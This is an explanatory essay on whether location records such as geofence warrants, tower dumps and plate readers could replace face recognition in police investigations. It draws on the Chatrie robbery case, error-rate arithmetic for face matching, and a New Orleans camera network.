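# Could location tracking replace face recognition in policing? The ethics of two ways to find a suspect

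## What is the argument that tracking could replace face recognition?

Police often have a crime but no suspect, and they can now look for one with face recognition or location searches. Face recognition software measures a face in an image and compares it with other faces, usually in photographs already labelled with names. Location searches use stored records of where phones, cars and people have been. Phone companies, app makers and roadside cameras produce huge numbers of these records, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Since so much location data exists, one might argue that police could manage without face recognition. One might also use the same fact to defend face recognition, on the grounds that people who are already tracked lose little more when a camera recognises them.

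On the afternoon of 20 May 2019, a man showed a gun in a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a mobile phone, but could find out nothing more. The law professor Jane Bambauer, in *Geofence Warrants Are the Future (and That's a Good Thing)*, adds that he had covered his face with the phone. The footage therefore didn't help police name him. They had also followed two false leads, one from a woman who named her ex-boyfriend and one from a bank employee who knew of a similar car.

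To name such a man, police need a trace he left and a list that connects such traces with names. For face recognition, these are a usable image and a gallery of photographs that includes him. For location tracking, they are a record that places a device at the credit union at ten to five and a company's customer accounts. The Midlothian police obtained a geofence warrant, a court order for a company's records of all devices inside a set area during a set period. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Fortune (2026) reported that police searched his home and found nearly $100,000 in cash, some of it in bands the teller had signed. He pleaded guilty and received a sentence of nearly 12 years.

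The location search gave police three names to look into, and they found the evidence against one of the men at his house. If he had not been carrying his phone that afternoon, there would have been no record of it at the credit union, and police might have had only whatever the cameras caught of his face.

### Investigation and surveillance

An investigation usually starts from suspicion, and police then gather evidence about the crime and about particular people. With this kind of surveillance, companies or public bodies record everyone beforehand, and police solve a later crime by searching the records. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Antoin O Lachtnain, who directs the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland, calls this detection by database query and contrasts it with the work of the television detective Columbo, who had to go out and find his clues. Now transport cards, road tolls,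 payments and number plates all leave records, and the phone is the "skeleton key" that links them to one another and to a person. The U.S. Supreme Court, quoting its own 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, made a similar point about phone records. Such tracking "runs against everyone" and reaches back in time, so police need not decide in advance whom to follow.

The Midlothian search was both investigation and surveillance. Police acted only after a robbery and first asked about one place and one hour. But they could ask only because Google had been logging the locations of hundreds of millions of people's phones about every two minutes.

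Writers who defend such searches focus on how police query the data. Bambauer distinguishes crime-driven investigation, which follows the circumstances of a crime to a suspect, from suspect-driven investigation, which watches a suspect for evidence of a crime. She thinks the crime-driven sort leaves less room for prejudice and hunches. Her later article, *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (Bambauer, 2024), groups geofence searches with DNA matching and face recognition from footage of a crime. All of them search many people's data, but designers can build them to disclose nothing until one person's data very probably matches the crime, and then only the relevant part. Critics are more concerned that the data is kept. Big Brother Watch's *The Conservatives forget civil liberties in their call to mandate facial recognition* warns that people's movements will become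 a "digital forensic record" that the authorities can retrieve at any time. Much of the disagreement about both technologies is over whether the intrusion happens when someone stores the data or when someone looks at it.

The distinction also matters for comparing the two methods fairly. To match a photograph, police need a gallery of portraits but no history of anyone's movements. If location searches replaced face matching, society would be exchanging a store of faces for a store of movements, and it is far from obvious that the store of movements is less intrusive.

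### What each method includes

"Face recognition" covers several practices, which Ferguson (2021) separates in an analysis of American constitutional law. Face identification compares an image of an unknown person with a gallery of named faces after the event. Live face recognition scans passers-by and immediately compares each face with a watchlist of people whom police want to find. Face tracking finds the same face across many cameras or recordings to reconstruct a person's movements. Ferguson also discusses verification, which checks that people are who they claim to be and does not help to find an unknown offender. Some practices fall between these categories, such as an app described by Computer Weekly, with which British officers photograph someone in the street and compare the picture with a watchlist. Timing can also matter in law. The Perpetual Line-Up's *A Risk Framework for Law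 Enforcement Face Recognition* notes that American courts have generally scrutinised searches that follow people in real time more closely than searches of past conduct.

A location record is a stored entry that puts a phone, vehicle or person at a place and time. Police can use such records to check on someone they already suspect, or they can run a reverse search, which starts from a place and time, to find out who was there. Two forms of reverse search are the geofence warrant and the tower dump, a list of all phones that connected to a mobile mast during a given period. For cars, police can use plate readers, which are cameras that record number plates with the time and place in a searchable database. The American company Flock Safety has more than 120,000 cameras active in 49 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’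 network*, and they record every vehicle that passes.

A location record can help identify someone even if it doesn't start with a name or other identifying details. The Cato Institute's *Baltimore Air Surveillance Should Cause Concerns* describes aerial cameras that showed each person in Baltimore as a single pixel, so analysts could not see who anyone was. But they could rewind the footage from a shooting to see where a suspect had come from, and play it forward to see where the suspect went. Once the footage shows someone going home to a particular address, police can soon work out who that person is.

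The two technologies also overlap, because face tracking produces location records. Cavanaugh (2021) explains that police with such a system could enter a name and get a log of places, or enter a place and get names. Cavanaugh argues that even if a single face match does not count as a search under the U.S. Constitution, combining many matches to show where someone has been should. So anyone who proposes to replace face recognition with tracking has to mean tracking by phone, vehicle or some other identifier. The proposal is most plausible as a replacement for face identification, which police use for the same purpose as a reverse search, to find out who committed a crime.

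### The argument and its twin

The replacement argument holds that comprehensive location records could solve the crimes for which police now want face recognition. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Most offenders leave a location record at or near the scene of the crime.
2. Police can search such records, both lawfully and in practice.
3. The search yields a name at least as reliably as a face does.
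4. So face recognition adds little to what police can already find out.

Each of the three premises has some support. More than nine in ten Americans own a smartphone, and Flock Safety, citing the International Association of Chiefs of Police, says that 70% of crime involves a vehicle. But ownership figures describe the general public, and offenders have a reason to behave differently. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* notes that geofence searches and tower dumps may return nothing if the perpetrators carry no phones or switch them off, and may return too many devices to be useful in a crowded area. Bulk surveillance does not guarantee a quick arrest either. *Facial Recognition AI* (Hu, 2025) describes how the suspect in the December 2024 killing of a health insurance executive in Manhattan evaded capture for several days, even though the city has one of the most sophisticated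 surveillance systems anywhere.

The premise about access has weakened since the Midlothian case. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the U.S. Supreme Court that it can no longer answer warrants for this data. Other companies have received such warrants, but Google was the only one known to respond. Police can therefore no longer use geofence warrants the way they did to find Chatrie, though they still have tower dumps and plate readers. In June 2026 the Court held that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, when they obtain the kind of location data Google held. It left a lower court to decide whether the Midlothian warrant was valid.

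Both methods give police a list of leads rather than a single culprit. *Closed Universe Searches* gives two examples of typical results, a geofence warrant that returns four phones present at a series of bank robberies and a face search that returns fifteen persons of interest. These numbers are only illustrations, so they do not show that geofence warrants are more reliable, and a shorter list is no use if the offender is not on it. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that it is uncertain how often geofence warrants work at all.

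Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion that face recognition adds little does not settle whether police should use it. One argument is that police should not use an intrusive tool they do not need, so they should give up face recognition because it seems redundant. Lawyers call this requirement necessity, a test of whether a less intrusive method would do. The opposite argument is that police may as well have face recognition, because a tool that reveals little new information can do little new harm. This is called the nothing-left-to-lose argument, since people who are already tracked have little more privacy to lose. It does not need the premise about reliability, only the premise that the privacy has already gone.

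The two arguments are in tension. If a face search reveals nothing that location records do not, then banning face searches protects hardly anyone, but if it does reveal more, it may solve crimes that location searches cannot. The overlap between the methods reduces both the benefit and the harm that face recognition adds, and what remains of each comes from cases where a face search reveals something that location records do not. These cases include a robber who leaves his phone at home, and a patient or protester who does the same so that nobody will know where she went. Face recognition is most useful against the robber and most intrusive for the protester because it can identify people who aren't carrying a phone.

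### Who actually holds these views

The four steps are a reconstruction, and it would be unfair to attribute them to any one person. None of the writers who come closest to the replacement argument defends all of it.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier comes close to the argument's starting point in his January 2020 essay *Modern Mass Surveillance*. He divides modern surveillance into three steps. Identification attaches a consistent label to a person, such as a face, a gait, a number plate or the unique number that a phone broadcasts. The label need not be a real name. Correlation joins data recorded under that label to data from other times and places, such as movements, purchases and contacts. Discrimination uses the result to treat people differently. He argues that a ban on face recognition makes no difference if surveillance systems respond by switching to phone identifiers. That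 is a claim about substitution, but Schneier wants rules for all three steps. He does not conclude that police should rely on phones instead, or that faces no longer matter. He later added a note saying that he had been too critical of campaigners, and that it "makes sense to focus on face recognition in the short term".

O Lachtnain describes a world in which the argument's premises would be true, but face recognition is still part of that world. He writes that face matching need not even be very accurate, because investigators can check it against more reliable data. That is a reason to combine the methods, and if anything it makes a mediocre face recognition system more useful. He asks for an open choice about the whole arrangement and does not recommend replacing one part with another. Bambauer makes a stronger case for location searches, suggesting that a geofence search may often be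 a proper "method of first resort" because it can spare innocent people the attention that false leads bring. But she defends using face recognition on crime footage for similar reasons.

The closest thing to a claim that tracking could replace face recognition comes from Flock, a company that sells number plate readers. The City of Bloomington, Illinois, reports that Flock believes a clear photograph of a number plate is the "most effective piece of information" for solving crime, and that it promises never to include face recognition. Together, these statements come close to saying that police can rely on plates without face recognition. But Flock has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and neither statement includes a comparison with face searches.

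Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, also supplies the premise of the opposite argument. In *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* (2026), he answers the charge of mass surveillance by saying that every one of his readers can already be tracked "to within a few feet by the phone in their pocket". He is defending plate readers, but the same reasoning applied to face recognition would be the nothing-left-to-lose argument. It largely leaves out the gap between what a phone makes possible and what police can actually see. The GDELT Project's *It's Today's Data Industry We Should Fear Not Tomorrow's Facial Recognition* starts from the same fact about phones but concludes that people should worry more about the data industry, which hardly justifies more cameras.

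The firm Veritone has built a substitute for face recognition, though not the location tracking this argument is about. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025) describes the software, Track, which follows people through recorded video by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Veritone's chief executive said the idea came from asking what to do "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said that following someone this way could be "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

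Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, rejects the premise that both arguments share. In Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, he calls face recognition categorically different from other surveillance because faces are hard to hide and cameras can capture them from far away. A person who wants to avoid location tracking can leave a phone behind or borrow a car. If the difference is as large as Hartzog thinks, face recognition is neither redundant nor harmless.

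The arguments can therefore fail in several places. Whether most offenders leave a record that police can use depends on how phone and vehicle searches work in practice, and whether face recognition adds anything depends on what it can do when those searches find nothing. Comparing the reliability of the two methods requires knowing how many crimes each helps to solve and how many innocent people each brings under suspicion. The nothing-left-to-lose argument holds only if a face search takes no further privacy from someone who is already tracked. Both arguments assume that police can trace almost any crime, and a world where they can might be a bad one even if the premises are true. Finally, showing that a redundant method should be forbidden requires an account of proportionality and some idea of what police will do when the law bans one method and allows the other.

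## How can location records identify a suspect?

Police can run a reverse search only if, when the crime happened, somebody was already storing location records that a computer can search by place and time. These records differ in how precisely and how often they record a position, and in whose movements they include. Those differences largely determine whether a search returns a handful of people or thousands.

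### Where the records come from

Of the sources of location records, mobile masts cover the most people. A phone that is on keeps connecting to nearby masts, and the phone company logs the connections for its own purposes, such as finding weak spots in its network. Most customers don't know the log exists. It shows which sector of the land around a mast the phone was in, but not the phone's exact location. In the *Carpenter* case, those sectors ranged from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, and the company logged the suspect's phone about 101 times a day.

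The U.S. Supreme Court compared these figures with Location History, the Google service behind the Midlothian search. Location History recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes, or about 720 times a day. Even the smallest *Carpenter* sector has more than 250 times the area of a circle with a 20-metre radius. Google achieved its precision by combining satellite positioning with signals from masts, Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth devices near the phone. It could also estimate which floor of a building someone was on.

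But Location History covered fewer people, because Google kept it off by default. In the robbery case, *United States v. Chatrie* (2022), trial judge M. Hannah Lauck found that about a third of active Google users had turned it on. That was still some 592 million accounts in October 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

Other apps supply a commercial market in location data. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes how an app with permission to use a phone's location can pass the coordinates to advertising networks, often during the split-second auctions in which advertisers bid to show the user an advert. Data brokers collect the coordinates, file them under the phone's advertising ID, and sell them to customers including government agencies. Coverage depends on which apps people use. U.S. Customs and Border Protection,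 which bought such data for almost five years, acknowledged that no single vendor covers all phones. The data usually arrives 18 to 24 hours late.

A plate reader records a vehicle's exact position, but only at the moment it passes the camera. The police force or its supplier keeps the record, and the vehicle register links the plate to an owner, who may not have been driving. For a reverse search, an officer lists the plates that passed the nearest cameras around the time of the crime. Police in Midlothian thought the robber might have left in a blue Buick. With a reader on the main road, they could have searched its records for blue Buicks.

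Travel cards, road tolls and bank cards also record which gate or till someone used, and at what minute. The transport operator or bank often knows the customer's name, but it doesn't learn where the customer goes in between, or anything about people who pay cash. Aerial video, by contrast, tracks everyone outdoors but doesn't show who they are. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court found that the Baltimore planes photographed around 90% of the city every second for about twelve hours a day, weather permitting.

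### From 19 phones to three names

Early geofence warrants asked Google to identify everyone in an area. Google objected, and in 2018 it worked out a three-step procedure with the U.S. Justice Department and other agencies. Google first gives police an anonymous list of the devices inside the area. Police choose some devices from the list and receive more data on their movements, still without names. Police then choose from those devices, and Google names the account holders.

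In Midlothian, a detective applied for a warrant on 14 June 2019, twenty-five days after the robbery. He drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union. The circle covered 17.5 acres, including the church next door. He asked Google for records of every device inside it between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., half an hour on either side of the crime. To answer, Google had to check the stored coordinates of every account with Location History. It returned 210 location points from 19 users, each point with a device number, a time, coordinates and an estimate of accuracy. That is about eleven points per user. A phone that stayed for the whole hour would have left about thirty, so many of the 19 users were probably there only briefly.

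The warrant required police to narrow this list by comparing each device's movements with the known facts of the crime. The robber could not have been carrying a phone that had left the area by 4:50, when he walked over from the church. A phone that stayed there long after the robbery more likely belonged to a witness.

Lauck found that the detective first asked Google for the extra movements and the names of all 19 users at once. He explained that he wanted to rule out accomplices, although he thought the first nine devices fitted better. A Google specialist rang to tell him that the warrant required him to narrow the list, and he then asked for the movements of those nine. Nothing in the court record shows that he told Google why he had picked them.

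Google supplied two hours of movements for these nine devices, from 3:50 to 5:50, this time including movements outside the circle, so police could see where each phone had come from and where it went next. Chatrie's lawyers later plotted three of the nine, whom they called Mr Green, Ms Yellow and Mr Blue. Mr Green had spent about 35 minutes at a hospital, crossed the circle at 4:41 and was in a residential neighbourhood before the robbery began. Ms Yellow had visited the credit union but was driving away by 4:36. Mr Blue appeared inside the circle for less than half a minute, apparently while driving down a nearby street. Chatrie's phone, by contrast, entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately afterwards.

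The detective then asked for three names, again without any recorded explanation, and Google sent them on 11 July. When he asked for further phone details on one of the accounts, Google refused because the warrant allowed no fourth step. The circle and the hour were fixed at the start, but the two cuts that narrowed the list from 19 people to the three who were named depended on one officer's judgement.

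### How several places narrow the field

Location records from a single crime scene can list many phones, and police have to work out which of the users behaved like an offender. If police think the same person committed several crimes, they can instead look for a phone that was present at more than one of the scenes. This comparison is most useful for a tower dump, which may list thousands of phones.

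Suppose a city has a million phones and the masts near each of two robberies logged 5,000 of them. If bystanders' movements are unrelated, a phone on the first list has a 1 in 200 chance of being on the second, so about 25 innocent phones will be on both. A third robbery would cut the expected number of innocent phones to about one-eighth, so the robber's phone would probably be the only one on all three lists.

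The number of innocent phones left depends heavily on the rule police use. With six robberies and a rule that keeps any phone logged near at least two of them, about 370 innocent phones would remain, because six scenes make fifteen pairs and some bystanders will have been near both scenes in each pair. Bystanders' movements are also related in practice. If 500 people drive past two of the scenes on the way home from work, all 500 may be on both lists, and so may delivery drivers and people who live between the scenes. The filter works best when the scenes are far apart and few people have an ordinary reason to visit both.

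Prosecutors in Mississippi proposed this kind of filter in 2025 while investigating gang crimes. According to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026), they asked for 10 to 30 minutes of records from each of six locations, and only for devices that had connected to two or more of the masts. The judge agreed that tower dumps are "uniquely effective" for linked crimes. But the areas included major highways at rush hour, and he estimated that the phone companies would have to search thousands or tens of thousands of records to find the overlaps.

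A few location records can be enough to distinguish one person from everyone else in a large dataset. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone mast records for 1.5 million people. They took a few records at random from one person's history and checked whether anyone else had been in the same places at the same hours. Four records were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half. In 2015, de Montjoye and other colleagues similarly found that four purchases were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million credit card users.

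Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that the share of people whom four location points single out falls only slowly as the population grows, even though more people could share the same points. They estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a country-sized dataset of 60 million, although the minimum they could guarantee was only 22%.

In these studies, the researchers chose points that they already knew to be in somebody's history, but a detective can't be sure that the offender's phone left a record at any of the crime scenes. The studies therefore don't show that police can identify 95% of offenders from four crime scenes. Police who single out a history must also find out whose it is, though that is often easy. In Chatrie's case, Google had removed the names from its data but left in the places where people apparently lived. An expert witness for Chatrie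 testified that he could probably have identified Mr Green, Ms Yellow and Mr Blue from the homes where their phones spent time, with the help of tax records and social media.

### When the search fails

A search of location records can return a list of users even if the robber left his phone at home. If Chatrie had done so, Google would presumably still have sent police a list of 18 users, and police could not have told from the list that the robber was missing. Some of the 18 might have looked suspicious enough to investigate. A robber who carried a phone could be missing too, since about two-thirds of Google users had not turned on Location History.

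An accurate record of a phone's location may also lead police to the wrong person. In an Arizona murder case that Resch describes, police jailed the holder of a Google account for six days. They later arrested another man, who had been using an old phone that was still logged in to that account. He sometimes drove the account holder's car too, so a plate reader could have seemed to confirm the phone record while repeating the same mistake.

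Imprecise location records can place someone inside a geofence who was never there. Google stored each position as a point with a circle of uncertainty around it, and aimed for a 68% chance that the phone was within that circle. But it used only the point to decide who was inside the geofence. One user in the Midlothian data had a circle with a radius of about 387 metres, which covered nearly seven times the area that police were searching. Lauck listed a restaurant, a hotel, several apartment buildings and a home for the elderly among the places where that person might really have been. Experts for both sides accepted that a search could include people who were outside the area and miss people who were in it, and Chatrie's expert thought that Mr Blue may have been wrongly included.

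Finally, the record may no longer exist. In 2020 Google announced that it would delete Location History by default after 18 months, and it later cut this to three months. The Midlothian police applied after less than four weeks, which would have been soon enough under either default. But under the three-month default, detectives who reopened a case after a year would have found records only for people who had chosen to keep them longer.

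### What police use now that Google's records are gone

For several years, American police relied on one company, Google, for this technique. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018, around 9,000 in 2019 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021, they made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Apple, by comparison, reported 36 in 2022 and 26 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

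Google also became less willing to cooperate. Google (2026) says in its brief to the Supreme Court that it has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, and that the police never replied in over 2,500 of those cases. One warrant would have covered more than a thousand people attending a funeral at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. Google announced in December 2023 that it would move Location History to users' devices, and by July 2025 it had moved or deleted all the Location History records on its servers.

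Google now stores location history on users' phones instead of keeping a central copy, so police can no longer look for an unknown suspect by asking Google which of several hundred million phones was near a credit union at ten to five. People who use the feature can still open Google Maps and see where they went last Tuesday. Police who already have a suspect can still seek a warrant to search that person's phone, and may find the history on it.

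Anyone who treats complete tracking as a settled fact faces a serious difficulty, because how much police can find out depends on who keeps the records, how long they keep them and whether the records are in one place. A company can change all three, and could later reverse those changes. The argument for replacing face recognition with location tracking depends on police still being able to search the records, so someone who makes it may have to oppose the kind of change that Google made to protect its users.

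In 2026, the main substitute for geofence warrants on phones is the tower dump, which police were using long before those warrants existed. It covers people who never turned on Location History, but it is much less selective. Resch reports that one warrant in a Nevada murder case, for masts near two places, produced records of 1,686 users from a single phone company. In New Jersey, police investigating a home invasion received information on about 10,477 users from more than 20 masts across about 193 square miles. All but three of those people had nothing to do with the crime. An Illinois judge approved a tower dump in 2023 only after prosecutors agreed to limit themselves to numbers that had appeared near at least two of five linked attacks. In August 2026, the Mississippi judge held that no warrant can authorise a tower dump, but Arnold & Porter point out that his decision does not bind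 any other court.

Phone companies also have more precise data than the usual mast log. A 2026 advisory from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers describes "area searches", in which police draw a boundary, as they would for a geofence, and ask a phone company which devices were inside it. The company can answer using Timing Advance, a measurement that reflects how long a signal takes to travel between phone and mast, and so how far apart they are. Owners do not need to opt in or even use their phones, so the association warns that these searches can take in many thousands more devices. The association opposes the technique, and its advisory gives no figures for how precise the results are.

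Some agencies buy the data instead. In 2025, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract that included Webloc, which lets agents draw a boundary on a map and see the phones inside it. The location data comes from the advertising market. Fog Data Science sold a similar service to local police for less than $10,000 a year. No judge has to approve these searches, but coverage is so patchy that a person's absence from the results is little evidence that they were elsewhere.

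Plate readers avoid some of these problems, since drivers cannot opt out and the cameras record a car's exact position. They don't help find an offender who stays on foot or drives only on roads without cameras.

So the precise records and the comprehensive ones are now mostly held by different parties. A detective investigating the Midlothian robbery today could ask the phone companies for a tower dump, but even the smallest sector in *Carpenter* covers more than four times the area of the 2019 search. With only one crime scene, the detective would have no second list of phones to compare with the first. If the robber's car had not passed a plate reader, the detective might have only hundreds or thousands of phone numbers and the footage of a man in a fisherman's hat.

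## How does face recognition identify a suspect, and what can it do that location records cannot?

If the credit union's cameras had recorded the robber's whole face, the Midlothian detective could have tried to identify him without his phone's location records. Face recognition software would have searched a set of photographs, such as mugshots or driving licence pictures, for the faces most like his.

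### From an image to a list of candidates

The software first detects the face in the image and aligns it, so that features such as the eyes sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Some older systems measured distances, such as the one between the eyes, but the individual numbers in a modern template usually have no such meaning. Developers train the network on many photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not.

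The software then compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. One common method treats each template as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and gives a higher score when the angle between the arrows is smaller.

A score means little on its own, because each developer uses a different scale. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave the pair a score of about 6,804 and another gave it 0.41. Both are strong matches, since fewer than 5 in 10 million pairs of different people would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 2,521, but 48% of pairs of different people would score at least that high.

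The system's owner sets a threshold, the lowest score at which the software reports a match. The threshold determines the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more genuine ones. The digital rights group EFF points out that the right balance depends on the use. A phone that sometimes fails to recognise its owner is a nuisance, but a false match with a mugshot could send armed officers after an innocent person.

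For investigations, police often skip the threshold and ask for the highest-scoring candidates. In one of Grother's examples, the best two candidates score 3.142 and 2.998. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the first. Without one, an examiner who reviews eight candidates will see one who scored 0.016. Real lists may contain twenty to fifty faces, according to Ferguson. Because no minimum score is required, police can get a full list even if the offender is not in the gallery.

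An examiner then decides whether any of the candidates is the right person. Under the New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, examiners compare features such as the eyes, ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. A second examiner should check the result, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The comparison is difficult because the software has picked out the people in the gallery who look most like the suspect, so even the wrong candidates may closely resemble them. The U.S. Department of Justice recommends that police treat a candidate only as a lead, so they still need other evidence to connect that person with the crime.

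### Whom each kind of search covers

Face identification covers everyone in the gallery, most of whom were nowhere near the crime. They are in the gallery because police once arrested them, or perhaps because they have a driver's license. A geofence search covers people who were nearby, whether or not any authority has their photograph, so it could catch a first-time offender whom a face search may miss.

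Live face recognition works in the opposite direction, searching everyone who walks past the camera. Police usually learn from an alert where a wanted person is now, so the method is more like following a known suspect's phone than running a reverse search.

Face tracking covers everyone who appears in the stored recordings, and police can start with a face whether or not they know the person's name.

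### How many strangers will match

A simple formula gives the number of false matches to expect above a given threshold:

Expected false matches = people searched × gallery size × false match rate

If police compare one image with a gallery of 12 million people, at a false match rate of one in a million, they should expect 12 false matches. If the offender is in the gallery and both photographs are good, he will probably score higher than those 12 people and appear at the top of the list. If he is not in the gallery, the top result will be a stranger. Even a score as strong as Lennon's would not identify the offender with certainty, because up to six strangers in a gallery of that size could be expected to reach it.

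Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a camera in a day and the watchlist has 250 names. At the same false match rate of one in a million, police should expect 50,000 × 250 × 1/1,000,000 = 12.5 false alerts. The watchlist is much smaller than the gallery in the first example, but the software searches it again for every passer-by. If five wanted people also walked past and the software recognised them all, about 70% of the alerts would be wrong.

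If everyone passed four such cameras, the expected number of false alerts would rise to 50, although some would be for the same person. The operator could raise the threshold until the false match rate was one in 100 million. One camera would then produce a false alert about every eight days, but would also miss more of the people police wanted.

These are averages, and some pairs of people are much more likely to match than others. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high scores between different people. Error rates also vary with age, sex and ethnic origin, so some groups can expect more false matches than others.

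### Good photographs and bad ones

On good photographs, the best software is very accurate. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found in a NIST test. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that its software ranked first in every type of mugshot search in NIST's August 2026 results, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. In a separate test using visa and border photographs, the company's software made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

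Grother also tested the software on himself by adding a 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching for it with later photographs. Ten algorithms could find him from a 2014 photograph taken in profile. But in at least one of the hardest cases, the right portrait was not among the top 50 results.

He concludes that a face search will succeed every time if police use a recent leading algorithm, the gallery contains a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and has only limited quality problems. Even then, he adds caveats for cases such as twins and partly covered faces. Police can choose the algorithm but not how an offender looked at the camera. NIST warned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent cooperative live-capture mugshot images", taken with an attendant present.

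A security camera high on a wall may capture more of a person's hat than his face. Movement blurs the image, distance leaves only a few pixels for the face, and compression discards detail to save storage. These problems make the software more likely to miss the right person, and they can also make a false match more likely. Grother shows an image of 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against the wrong person, and he found that the false match rate rises as a face turns away from the camera. A threshold that works well for mugshots may therefore produce many more false matches when police use a poor image. If the false match rate were ten times higher, the 12 false matches in the first example would become 120.

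Face recognition can work on video. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, tested algorithms on footage of people who often never faced the camera. Between 2015 and 2024, the best algorithm's miss rate fell from 26% to 1% in a public space and from 35% to 5% on a concourse. Video lets the software choose the clearest of many frames. But the best algorithm still missed 20% of people in television footage of celebrities. Their heads were often turned, and their gallery photographs were also less controlled. In a separate long-range test with cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres but much less accurate at 650 metres.

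The concourse and public-space tests also used galleries much smaller than the largest mugshot gallery, with 48,000 and 4,800 people respectively. Police who search 12 million people with a frame from a concourse camera make 250 times as many comparisons as the concourse test did, so they need a much stricter threshold to keep the number of false matches the same. That will raise the miss rate above 5%, though the test can't show by how much.

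### Four crimes compared

A face search links a person seen in footage to a name, and the footage may show that person committing the crime. A location search links a device to a place, so it shows only that the device was nearby. But a phone record may distinguish between identical twins whose faces the software confuses.

If a robber wears a mask, face identification will probably fail unless another camera caught him before he put it on or after he took it off. A tower dump may help if he brought a phone, and a plate reader may help if he drove. The Midlothian robbery was similar, since the robber hid his face with his phone and the phone's location records led police to him. But a robber careful enough to wear a mask may also leave his phone at home.

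Face identification has an advantage over location records when a shop theft is caught on camera. The footage shows which customer took the goods, and a camera at the door may have a good view of the thief's face. If the thief's photograph is in the gallery, police may have a name within minutes. A tower dump would also list other customers, staff and people in nearby flats, and would give police little to distinguish the thief from them. A plate reader could be more useful than a tower dump if another camera showed the thief getting into a car.

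Neither method helps much at the start of an online fraud investigation. The fraudster may be in another country, so police can't use the victim's location to find him, and any photograph he sent may show someone else, since pictures are easy to copy from social media. Police would normally begin with bank accounts and internet records. If these led to someone withdrawing the money from a cash machine, police would have a place, a time and perhaps a face on camera, and could try both methods.

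After an assault in a crowd, location records may place hundreds of people within a few metres of the victim, far too many to single out the attacker, and a phone's recorded position is often not precise enough to show who was standing next to whom. If a bystander filmed the attack, police can pick out the attacker in the video and search for that face alone. But the image may be blurred or partly blocked by other people, and if nobody filmed the attack, police have no face to search for. They might then use location records to look for witnesses, or to check the movements of someone the victim had named.

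So the argument for replacement is fairly strong for the masked robbery, where face recognition is of little use, but weak for the shop theft and the assault. In those two cases police know which person they want to identify, but they can't tell from a list of nearby phones which one is his.

### When face recognition becomes location tracking

The contrast between faces and locations applies well to face identification but much less well to the other two uses of face recognition, as a camera network in New Orleans shows. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes 200 cameras with face recognition, which residents and businesses installed on private property. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs the network. For about two years, Project NOLA sent alerts to police officers' phones when a camera recognised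 someone on a list of wanted people, and police made dozens of arrests with its help.

Each alert gave a name, a place and a time, which makes it a location record. Lagarde can also enter a name or an image and retrieve all the network's video clips of that person from the past 30 days, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). The Century Foundation had warned in 2017 that face recognition could be used with cameras scattered around a city to map someone's movements for weeks, even though the tracking would hardly ever be continuous.

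Like plate readers, the network's cameras record only what passes them. When ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, the network spotted two of them in the French Quarter. One then "walked out of our grid", as Lagarde put it in a report archived by the AI Incident Database.

It is hard to tell how accurate the alerts are. Lagarde told Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) that the system produces hundreds of hits on busy days, from a list of about 250 people. Cameras may recognise the same person many times, so a high number doesn't necessarily mean that many hits are wrong. But Project NOLA has not published a full account of its cases, and The Washington Post could not establish whether the system had misidentified anyone.

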